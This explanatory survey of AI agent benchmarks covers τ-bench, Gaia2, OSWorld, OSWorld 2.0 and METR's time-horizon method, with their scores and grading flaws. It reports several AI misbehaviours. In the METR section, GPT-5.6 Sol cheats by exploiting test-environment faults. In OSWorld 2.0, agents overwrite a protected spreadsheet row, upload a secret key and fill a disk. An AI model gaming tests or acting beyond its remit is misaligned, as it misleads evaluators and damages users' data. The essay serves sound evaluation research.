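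A simulated customer that followed its instructions perfectly would not necessarily be realistic. Barres and colleagues gave some simulated telecom customers a personality, and agents generally did worse with a retired librarian who found technology overwhelming than with an office administrator who was used to her phone. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) tests realism more directly. It replaces simulated customers with people but keeps the agent, tasks and grading the same, and measures how far the simulated customers' behaviour diverges from people's. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which also uses τ-bench, concludes that simulated customers are unreliable proxies for human ones.

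That is a serious problem for anyone who takes a score of 85% to mean the agent will resolve 85% of real calls. It matters less when comparing two agents that face the same simulated customer, unless one happens to suit that customer's habits. The benchmark is also limited by language. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version, notes that the original is centred on English and that an earlier extension to five other languages relied mainly on machine translation, which made the conversations unnatural.

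### Gaia2 and a phone that doesn't wait

In τ-bench, the customer waits however long the agent takes to reply. Meta released Gaia2 in September 2025 to test agents in surroundings that keep changing. The benchmark runs on a platform called Agents Research Environments (ARE). Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) describe both in *Gaia2*.

The agent works on a simulated phone with 12 apps, including email, chats, a calendar and a taxi service, and 101 tools for using them. The phone comes in ten versions, each filled with the contacts, messages and appointments of an invented owner. ARE runs a clock and a schedule of events. Some events happen at a set time, and others happen after a set delay, such as a friend's reply two minutes after the agent writes to her. The time the model spends generating text counts on this clock, so a message can arrive or a deadline can pass while the model reasons.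 Before each call to the model, the harness adds any new notifications to the prompt.

People wrote 800 scenarios, which fall into five groups. Execution scenarios require a long series of changes, such as updating the ages of many contacts. Search scenarios require gathering information from several apps, such as to find the city where most of the owner's friends live. In ambiguity scenarios, the request is unclear or impossible, and the agent should ask about it before acting.

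Adaptability scenarios change partway through. In one, the owner is going to view a property with a friend, and the agent has to update the calendar if the friend suggests another property or time. In time scenarios, the agent has to act at the right moment. In one, it must message some colleagues to ask who will order a taxi, then order one itself if nobody answers within three minutes.

Another 320 scenarios are modified versions of a smaller set. In the noise versions, tools fail at random or change the inputs they accept, and irrelevant messages arrive. In the Agent2Agent versions, other agents control some of the apps, and the main agent has to send them instructions.

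### Checking the agent's changes

Gaia2's ARE Verifier checks every action that changes something on the phone. The agent can read any number of messages without penalty, but its changes must match a list that the scenario's author prepared, including how many times it uses each tool. An extra message to Kaida would therefore count against it.

The checker directly compares values that must match exactly, such as the ID of a calendar event, and uses a language model to judge flexible ones, such as the wording of an email. It also checks that actions that depend on each other happened in the right order and that timed actions fell within a permitted window. Independent actions can come in any order.

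Froger and colleagues compared the checker's verdicts with human ones on 450 runs. The verdicts matched 98% of the time, and 99% of the runs the checker passed were real successes. When a language model judged the runs by itself, its verdicts matched the human ones 72% of the time, and 53% of the runs it passed were real successes.

### Scores, and the cost of thinking

The scores below are from the original experiments, in which every model used the same simple harness and attempted each scenario three times. GPT-5 is listed at its lowest and highest reasoning settings.

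| Kind of scenario | GPT-5 (minimal) | GPT-5 (high) | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | 31.9% | 69.2% | 57.9% | 39.2% |
| Search | 26.2% | 79.6% | 59.8% | 57.7% |
| Ambiguity | 20.6% | 51.9% | 24.2% | 18.1% |
| Adaptability | 19.2% | 40.4% | 38.1% | 17.5% |
| Time | 5.2% | 0.0% | 8.1% | 7.3% |
| Noise | 13.1% | 35.4% | 27.7% | 20.4% |
| Agent2Agent | 11.5% | 17.9% | 27.9% | 20.4% |
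| Overall | 18.2% | 42.1% | 34.8% | 25.8% |

More reasoning raised GPT-5's score on every kind of scenario except time, where it fell from 5.2% at the minimal setting to 2.3% at low and zero at high. To test whether slowness was the cause, the researchers reran the time scenarios with the clock stopped while the model was generating. GPT-5 (high) then scored 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. GPT-5 (high) could evidently work out what to do in about a third of these scenarios, but acted too late in all of them when the clock was running.

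*SCLATE* (2026), a platform for testing agents that learn over time, found a problem with how Gaia2 grades its time scenarios. The original software ends a turn and grades it when the agent first messages the user. An agent that writes "I've messaged your colleagues and will check back in three minutes" may therefore fail before the three minutes are up. In SCLATE's runs under the original rules, all the time scenarios failed, including some in which the agent later finished on time. A low score may therefore partly reflect an agent's habit of reporting progress, though this can't explain all of GPT-5's zero, since the same model scored 34.4% when its thinking was counted as taking no time.

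Froger and colleagues suggest that agents should respond quickly to routine events and save long reasoning for difficult ones. Faster hardware would also help, because the time scenarios measure elapsed time rather than the amount of reasoning. A score on these scenarios therefore depends partly on the company that serves the model, and it could change even if the model stays the same.

### What researchers have measured since

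*ARE* (2025), the first paper on the platform, predicted rapid gains and said that Gaia2 was not an "AGI-level" benchmark. But in June 2026 the top entry on Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard*, where developers report their own scores, was still GPT-5 (high), with the 42.1% that Meta had submitted the previous September. Models improved considerably on other tests in those nine months, so it is more likely that developers stopped submitting results than that progress stopped.

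Researchers still use the scenarios, but in ways that make scores hard to compare. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) tests agents on 128 of them. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) trains models on some of the public scenarios, tests them on others and uses a different model as the judge. Training and testing use different phones, so the contacts and messages in the test are new to the model, but the apps and tools are the same.

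### Rules in writing and rules to discover

Both benchmarks require less adaptation than their changing circumstances suggest. Mara's agent knows exactly what the airline permits, though not what she wants. In the Kaida scenario, the request includes instructions for what to do if she proposes another time. The agent still has to notice her message and connect it with the request, which no model in the original tests did reliably. But the scenario's author chose the surprise and wrote down the correct response in advance. In ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, the agent has to find out what its actions do and what counts as winning. The noise scenarios come a little closer to this when the inputs a tool accepts change.

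τ-bench's airline and retail rules have also been public since 2024, so newer models may remember them. Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), in *τ^τ-Bench*, took this seriously enough to replace every value in both policies. Their benchmark removes the policy document as well. An AI developer receives a company's handbooks, emails, spreadsheets and call recordings, and can question a simulated client. From these it has to work out the rules and build a customer-service agent, which then faces simulated customers.

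The best developer, Claude Opus 5, built agents that passed 23.9% of the conversations. An expert working with AI help, and choosing from the same models, built agents that passed 82.2%. The expert already knew the rules, so the comparison favors the expert, but it shows that the available models could do the job when given the right instructions and design. The AI developers mostly searched the records by keyword. On the largest bank task, each opened fewer than 80 of about 1,700 files.

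The developers also seldom asked the client questions. On tasks where only the client knew some of the rules, developers that asked nothing scored 16% on average, and those that asked at least four questions scored 50%. One developer searched three times for a missing memo about a minimum deposit, decided that its absence was part of the task and submitted its agent without the rule. The client would have supplied the figure, $2,500, if asked.

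## OSWorld: operating a computer through its screen

The agents in τ-bench and Gaia2 call tools by name from a list that explains what each one does. Much everyday software offers no such list, because its designers expected people to use it with a screen, mouse and keyboard. *OSWorld* (2024), a benchmark from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, tests whether agents can use a computer that way. It has 369 tasks in real applications such as LibreOffice, Chrome and the image editor GIMP, though most evaluations leave out eight that need a Google account.

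### One task, from screenshot to check

Each task gives the agent an instruction and a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, that runs Ubuntu, a version of Linux. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the benchmark, describes a task in which the user complains that a spreadsheet's cells are too big to click on and asks the agent to "zoom out a little bit".

The first screenshot shows the spreadsheet at 260% of its normal size. The model has to find the zoom control and estimate its position in pixels. It then writes a line of Python that moves the mouse there and clicks. The harness runs the line and returns a new screenshot. If the click missed, nothing will have changed, and the model has to detect this and try again. Once the cells look a sensible size, the model reports that the task is finished.

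A script then inspects the machine. For this task, it checks only that the zoom level has gone down, so an agent that shrank the sheet to an unreadable 10% would pass. The agent can use a menu, a keyboard shortcut or the mouse, because the script doesn't check the method. In other tasks, the script might compare a finished document with a prepared one. About 8% of the tasks are impossible, usually because the application lacks the feature the user wants, and the agent passes these only by saying that they can't be done.

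Most tasks are about this small. The median task takes six actions, such as clicks or text entries, and only 12% take more than 20. College students who tried the tasks for the original study took a median of two minutes. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* page lists their success rate as 72.36%, compared with 12.24% for the best model at release in April 2024.

### Repairing the tasks

Errors in the benchmark caused some of those early failures. Over the next 15 months, AI companies and other users reported about 300 problems, and a team of roughly ten people spent two months fixing them. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes the repairs.

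Many problems came from live websites. A speed-test site had removed the export button that one task required, and a car rental company had started asking visitors to prove they were human. The team replaced some sites with similar ones, moved booking dates and rewrote checks that depended on a page's exact layout.

Other checks had rejected correct work. One task is to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document, and an agent could reasonably either change the blank line between them or leave it alone. The revised check accepts both. The designers had also marked a request to customise a code editor's background as impossible, but agents could do it by installing an extension.

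XLANG Lab reports that it mainly changed the checks and edited instructions only when it had to, to keep scores comparable. But Epoch found that XLANG Lab had changed most of the instructions in the July 2025 release and another 10% since then. Comparisons between 2024 scores and later ones are therefore unreliable.

### Past the human score

In July 2025, the best agent on the repaired tasks was CoACT-1, one of the agents that combine a reasoning model with elaborate software. It scored 60.76%. Claude 4 Sonnet, the best general-purpose model without such software, scored 43.9%.

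Models reached the human score in early 2026. LLM Stats lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 72.7%, and Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)* lists GPT-5.4 at 75%. In June, R&D World (2026) collected scores from the developers' own documents, including 78.7% for GPT-5.5 and 85.0% for Claude Fable 5. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results from 7 August, lists Fable 5 at 86.0% and Intelligence-Indeed Agent first at 90.2%.

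Repairs can explain only part of this rise. The gap between Claude 4 Sonnet and Fable 5 is 42 percentage points, and the later instruction changes that Epoch counted would account for only about 10 of them, even if every change had turned a failure into a success.

The comparison with people is weaker because the students worked on the unrepaired tasks and the models worked on repaired ones. Epoch suspects that some of the students' failures came from unclear instructions, faulty checks or lack of motivation. A score of 73% therefore doesn't establish that a model had overtaken the students, although 86% leaves a larger margin to allow for the difference between the tests.

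### How much of the test needs the screen

Epoch's review covers a version of OSWorld from after the 2025 repairs. One author classified every task, and the other checked a random sample. They found that an agent could do about 15% of the tasks entirely by typing commands in a terminal. Some of these tasks specify using the terminal, such as a request to force a frozen program to quit from the command line.

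In another 30% of tasks, a script can replace much of the intended mouse work. In one task, the agent must fill every blank cell in a range with the value above it. Instead of working in the spreadsheet as a person would, a model can check which file is open and change it with a few lines of Python. Epoch saw Claude Sonnet 4 install packages for editing spreadsheets even though its harness had no tool for running code.

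A higher score may therefore reflect better programming instead of better use of the screen. Yutori lists Fable 5's 86.0% among results from models that had no separate channel for running code. Fable 5 had to work through the screen, but it could still have opened a terminal window there. Whether an agent uses a script or the mouse doesn't matter to someone who just wants the cells filled, but it does matter for software that agents can't control with commands.

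Epoch also found many instructions ambiguous. One asks the agent to align a text box to the right, which could mean moving the box or only the text inside it. Epoch's two authors disagreed about whether this was a fair task. Human testers solved 72% of the tasks, so ambiguity can have made them fail on at most 28%. Epoch treats 28% as the limit on how many tasks ambiguity can affect, but more of the instructions could be ambiguous, because people can correctly guess what an ambiguous instruction means.

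About 10% of the tasks had serious errors. In one, the user asks to see rental cars available from the 10th to the 11th of next month, and the check fails any agent that doesn't set both times to noon, though the user never asked for that. Another 10% or so relied on live websites. The check for a task to find a cheap hotel on TripAdvisor looked for particular elements at exact positions in the page's code, so a redesign of the site would make the task unsolvable.

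These faults leave the leading agents little room to improve their scores. An agent that scores 90.2% on 361 tasks fails about 35 of them, and a 10% error rate would mean about 36 faulty tasks. The failed tasks may not be the faulty ones, because some faulty checks are too lenient and XLANG Lab may have fixed others, but a difference of a few points at this level is weak evidence of a difference in ability.

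Grading the steps as well as the result shows in more detail how an agent performed. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and has language models judge whether the agent met each one. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on this test and 83.4% on OSWorld. The lower score doesn't necessarily mean worse work, since an agent that takes an unexpected route may skip a subgoal it didn't need. But grading subgoals can distinguish an agent that clicks in the wrong place from one that wastes its actions on something irrelevant.

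### OSWorld 2.0

On 26 June 2026, XLANG Lab released a successor with much longer tasks. The 108 tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 on the original benchmark.

In one task, the user wants to submit an expense claim through an old-fashioned company website. The agent has to read a guide to the system, find the receipts in an email account and match them with charges on a bank's website. The form also requires employee details that appear only in an earlier claim. While the agent is working, a new email arrives that changes what the user can claim. The documents contain an inconsistency that the agent can't resolve alone, so it should ask the user, played by another language model, before it submits anything.

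The email, bank and expense sites are among 31 that XLANG Lab built and hosts. Hosting them avoids much of the trouble with live websites and lets the graders inspect what the agent changed on each site.

A task has 27 checkpoints on average, most of which a program can verify from the final files and records. The partial score is the average share of checkpoint credit that the agent earns. Epoch AI reports binary accuracy, a stricter measure that counts a task only if the agent passes every checkpoint. The two scores can differ widely. An agent with an independent 95% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints would have a partial score of 95% but complete only about 25% of its tasks (0.95^27).

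Claude Opus 4.8 did best in the original experiments, with a partial score of 54.8% and a strict score of 20.6%, at a cost of about $72 per task. It therefore earned an average of about 43% of the credit on tasks it didn't complete. GPT-5.5's partial score was almost as high, at 49.5%, and it cost about $25 per task, but it completed only 13.0% of the tasks. Raising its limit from 150 steps to 500 made almost no difference. None of the models in that analysis completed any task that takes people more than 163 minutes.

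The agents could generally click the right things and write working code. Their failures more often came from losing track of a requirement, missing a message, guessing when they should have asked or submitting work without checking it. In a purchasing task, chat messages changed the budget and the approved suppliers after the agent had begun. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 worked through the visible application and kept the spreadsheet intact, but missed one of the approvals. More broadly, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and programming interfaces, while Opus 4.7 divided its effort evenly between those and the screen.

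Even among tasks that people could do in under half an hour, 44% were hard for the agents by the paper's measure. In one of these, an advertisement drifts across a hotel booking page. The model clicks where the close button was in a screenshot, but by then the button has moved.

An agent can also do damage while making progress on a task. XLANG Lab added separate side-effect checks to some tasks and found that one agent had uploaded a project to a code-hosting site with a secret access key still in it. Another agent noticed that the computer had 398 MB free, then downloaded 372 MB of audio, which filled the disk.

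### Scores in the second half of 2026

Scores rose quickly after June, but developers ran the test in different ways. Steel, a website that tracks benchmark results, had collected these scores by late November.

| System | Partial score | Strict score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | Benchmark authors' run |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta's run |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Run by Snorkel AI, a contributor to the benchmark |
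| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% | Run by Simular, also a contributor |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic's run, with modified tasks and grading |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.7% | Not listed | OpenAI's run, offline tasks only |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | Not listed | Google's best of three runs, offline tasks only |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 70.5% | Not listed | OpenAI's run, offline tasks only |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | Not listed | OpenAI's run, offline tasks only |

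Sai earned more partial credit than Muse Spark but completed fewer tasks, so which one ranks higher depends on the measure. No agent with a listed strict score completed half of the tasks. Scores on the offline tasks, the subset that works without internet access, are not directly comparable with the others. Steel lists two partial scores for GPT-5.6 Sol, 62.6% from the model's launch and 65.7% on the offline tasks.

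In OpenAI's simulations of latency, the delay a user would experience, GPT-6 Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol took roughly 75, although Astra scored about seven points higher. Astra's time is also less than half the median human time for the full benchmark, but its partial score of 72.6% means it missed more than a quarter of the credit. Someone would still have to find errors such as a missing receipt or a wrong account code, which could take up much of the time saved.

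Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reports that the model beat Fable 5's best result on OSWorld 2.0 at just over a third of the cost.

### Familiar and unfamiliar software

A score near 90% on the original OSWorld is good evidence that an agent can carry out short requests in ordinary language using common desktop software, either through the screen or by bypassing it. This requires broader tool use than τ-bench does, because nobody tells the agent which operations exist or what inputs they take.

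The evidence is mostly about Linux. Epoch considers this a minor limitation, since training on one operating system also helps on others. But *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks* (Ellis, 2026) reports on a test published in November that covers Windows, macOS, phones and the web as well as Ubuntu. On that test, agents were still well behind people in working reliably across platforms and in finishing long tasks.

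OSWorld provides much weaker evidence that an agent can learn unfamiliar software. People have written tutorials and forum posts about LibreOffice and GIMP for many years, and some of the benchmark's tasks come from such sources. A model may therefore have learned which menu to use before it sees the screen. By contrast, some of the students probably had to learn GIMP as they went along, which Epoch thinks explains many of their slowest attempts.

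OSWorld 2.0 goes further, because 22 of its tasks require the agent to follow a tutorial, as in the expense claim. But the agent still reads how the system works, whereas in ARC-AGI-3 it must find out by trying things. Every task also starts from its own prepared workspace, so the score doesn't measure whether an agent that had struggled through one expense claim would file the next one faster. The task writers, by contrast, had time to learn the professional software by watching tutorials, reading the documentation and experimenting before they designed tasks for it.

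## METR's time horizon: how long a task an agent can finish

METR's time horizon puts tasks of all lengths on a single scale, the time a skilled person needs to do them. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. This rose from about four minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, to about a working week for GPT-6 Astra in 2026. By contrast, a percentage on the original OSWorld, whose tasks take people about two minutes, can't be converted into a percentage on OSWorld 2.0, whose tasks take about 1.6 hours.

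### From timed people to a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., March 2025) introduced the method using 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take a person anywhere from a few seconds to many hours. An easy task might involve looking up a fact, while a harder one might involve training a classifier. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result.

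METR pays professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people typically attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours. For 29% of the tasks in the current suite, METR had no usable timings and used an expert's estimate instead.

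The agent then attempts every task several times, usually six or eight. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the chance of success on a task of length t:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, because the formula gives one half when t equals h. The slope β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR fits the curve by finding the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. Some tasks belong to families of similar ones, so METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

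Solving the formula for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Suppose an agent has an h of 10 hours and a β of 0.8. Its 80% horizon is 10 × (1/4)^1.25, or about 1.8 hours. On the same curve, it has an 86% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 25% chance of completing a 40-hour task. Its 99% horizon would be about two minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many very short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate.

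### What the number does not mean

The hours in a 12-hour horizon measure how long a task takes a person, not how long an agent can run. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The tasks cover only a few kinds of technical work, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent can do half of all jobs that take a person 12 hours.

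Even within METR's suite, an agent's success rate can vary widely between tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon doesn't give the agent's chance of success on any particular task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it put at 2 hours 17 minutes at the time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone with a particular two-hour task would therefore learn more about whether GPT-5 can do it by trying it twice than by looking at the horizon.

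The people METR times start without any background in the project. A two-hour task is one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the code might need far less time. METR also requires a task to be a single piece of work that can't easily be divided. A set of a thousand one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task, not a thousand-hour one, because a thousand people could do them in parallel.

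### Doubling times

Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models. They also found that the leading models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced the task suite with Time Horizon 1.1, a larger suite of 228 tasks. Of these, 31 take a person eight hours or more, up from 14 in the earlier suite. METR also moved the tests to different software, which changed most estimates only slightly.

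| Model | 50% horizon, old suite | 50% horizon, new suite | Confidence interval, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

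Estimates for old models fell and those for recent models rose, so the trend became steeper. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, and the one since 2024 from 109 days to 89. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR kept the old estimates for the earliest models. A doubling time of 165 days multiplies the horizon by 4.6 in a year, and one of 131 days multiplies it by 6.9. That is a large change for a task list revision that kept most of the old tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It considers the new suite better overall, but acknowledges having no strict rule for which tasks to include.

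On 3 March 2026, METR made another correction, removing a penalty on steep slopes from its fitting procedure. The penalty had made every curve a little too flat. Most of the evidence about a strong agent comes from tasks shorter than its horizon, so a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

### Running out of hard tasks

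Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has an estimated horizon of 12 hours, about twice that of the previous leader. But the estimate's confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, as *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out, and METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". METR needs some tasks that a model fails in order to find the limit of its ability, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the suite.

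Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, and none takes more than 30. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is therefore beyond the longest task and depends entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks.

The suite has so few long tasks that a handful can change the result a great deal. About 15% of the suite is public. When METR left out the public tasks in a check published in March, most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to a little over 7. Nearly all of the difference came from tasks taken from RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 seems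 to be particularly good at optimisation, which the RE-Bench tasks require.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR's measurement nearly failed for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model's horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated cheating. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids, and it normally marks such attempts as failures. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

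| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Marking a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Marking it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

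METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had provided. That is reasonable for a safety assessment, but the judgement can't be used to test whether the trend continued, because it assumes that it did.

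### The update of November 2026

On 20 November METR published a successor to these measurements, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested public models on abilities relevant to how much AI could speed up AI research. They say in the full title that these abilities are getting harder to measure. The update includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review.

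On tasks with checkable answers, the horizon kept growing exponentially. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Both figures fit the earlier data. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February, and growth at that rate gives about 46 hours by September, when OpenAI released Astra. The doubling time, about 110 days, is also close to METR's earlier estimates for the period since 2023.

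The longer tasks address the shortage of long tasks that made the measured time horizon of Opus 4.6 so uncertain, but they make METR rely more on estimated human times. Even in Time Horizon 1.1, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Paying several experts to spend a week each on one task is expensive, and some of them will fail and provide no completion time.

Models did much worse on work that requires judgement. In one task, they designed new evaluations of AI systems, but the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Newsroom America connects this to how developers train models. Reinforcement learning has produced large gains in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answer, but it is harder to apply when success is vague or slow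 to appear, as with the choice of a research direction.

The result shows that a horizon of a week on checkable tasks doesn't necessarily mean a model can replace a week of work by a METR researcher. It doesn't show that models are worse than people in general at designing evaluations, because being useful to METR's own staff is a demanding standard that many competent programmers might also fail to meet. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the more open-ended tests and was not surprised by the results.

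### How much depends on the shape of the curve

METR's logistic curve implies that a strong model will almost always succeed at very short tasks, but strong models occasionally fail even trivial ones. A steep curve would give these failures a very low probability, so the fitting procedure flattens the whole curve to accommodate them, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one.

METR showed that better results on short tasks can lower a model's 50% horizon. It took the results of Opus 4.6 and changed every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The altered results were at least as good as the real ones on every task, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

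Fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raises their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Curves with the same slope for every model best predicted unseen results. These changes are large but mostly stay within the published intervals, and METR still regards the choice of tasks as the biggest source of uncertainty.

Nguyen and Fithian question a different assumption, that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI model. They reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models, replacing that straight-line relation with a flexible curve, which predicted unseen results better. Difficulty rose steadily with length over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

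Much of the rise from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to about 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 falls in that flat stretch, so the growth in those years probably overstates how much the models improved. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially, and outside the flat stretch their curve is close to METR's. Their finding is no reason to discount the later rise from one hour to twelve.

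### Human timings

The vertical axis of METR's chart depends on a small number of people. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that these people are also a biased sample, drawn largely from METR researchers' peers. METR describes the people in the sample as skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, most of whom attended highly ranked universities.

METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. Even random errors of this size bias the results, because the tasks that appear longest are disproportionately those whose lengths METR has overestimated, so a model that solves them gets too much credit. One correction for this lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, though METR stresses that the correction is uncertain.

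Failed human attempts create an error in the opposite direction. If three people give up on a task and a fourth finishes it in two hours, METR records two hours, although a typical professional would need longer. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that accounting for failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%. If the people METR timed were, as a group, faster or slower than professionals in general by about as much as individuals differ from one another, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

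Doubling times are much more robust, changing by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. If every task takes twice as long as METR recorded, every model's horizon doubles, but the time between doublings stays the same. Only errors that grow or shrink with task length can distort the trend. For instance, if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the long tasks are longer than they appear, and the horizon has grown faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

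### Whether agents fail at a constant rate

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation of METR's curves in 2025. Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of human working time that a task contains. This is compounding error again, with minutes in place of steps, and it gives the agent a half-life, like a radioactive atom:

p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The formula has no separate slope parameter, so the half-life alone determines the horizon at every success rate. The 80% horizon is always 32% of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1.4% of it. An agent with a half-life of 10 hours could do 3.2-hour tasks with 80% reliability but only 9-minute tasks with 99% reliability.

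The measured 80% horizons are shorter than this. Kwa and colleagues found them to be about a fifth of the 50% horizons, and for Opus 4.6 the ratio was about a tenth. Noise in the human timings accounts for part of the difference, because it flattens the fitted curve. But the ratio for Opus 4.6 is still only about a sixth after METR corrects for noise.

METR also tried a Weibull curve, which generalises Ord's formula by letting the failure rate rise or fall over the course of a task. It predicted unseen results about as well as the logistic curve. With the noise correction, it gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 6 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 14 minutes. These figures imply that the failure rate declines as tasks get longer, so the agent does better on very long tasks than its record on short ones would suggest if the rate were constant.

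The failure rate may decline because some tasks suit an agent and others don't, rather than because agents become more careful as they work. The unsuitable tasks would then account for many of the failures at every length, even among short tasks. GPT-5's results on tasks of around two hours also suggest this. If every task had the same constant failure rate, GPT-5 would succeed in all six attempts on at most about 6% of tasks in that range, but it did so on about a third. Ord's formula is therefore a fair rough guide to how success declines across the suite, but a poor explanation of why an agent fails a particular task.

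### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, and Witkin lists several differences that METR had already pointed out. Software scores every result, which rules out tasks whose quality is a matter of judgement. The agent doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone, rarely has to economise on a scarce resource and can usually recover from a mistake. Witkin concludes that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

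METR's own studies support part of this criticism. Kwa and colleagues found that models did much worse on less structured, "messier" tasks. In later work, agents' performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of only running automatic tests. METR also found similar exponential growth in other domains, but with horizons of very different lengths, and it expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. An agent with a 12-hour horizon in programming might therefore have a horizon of a few minutes in some other kind of work.

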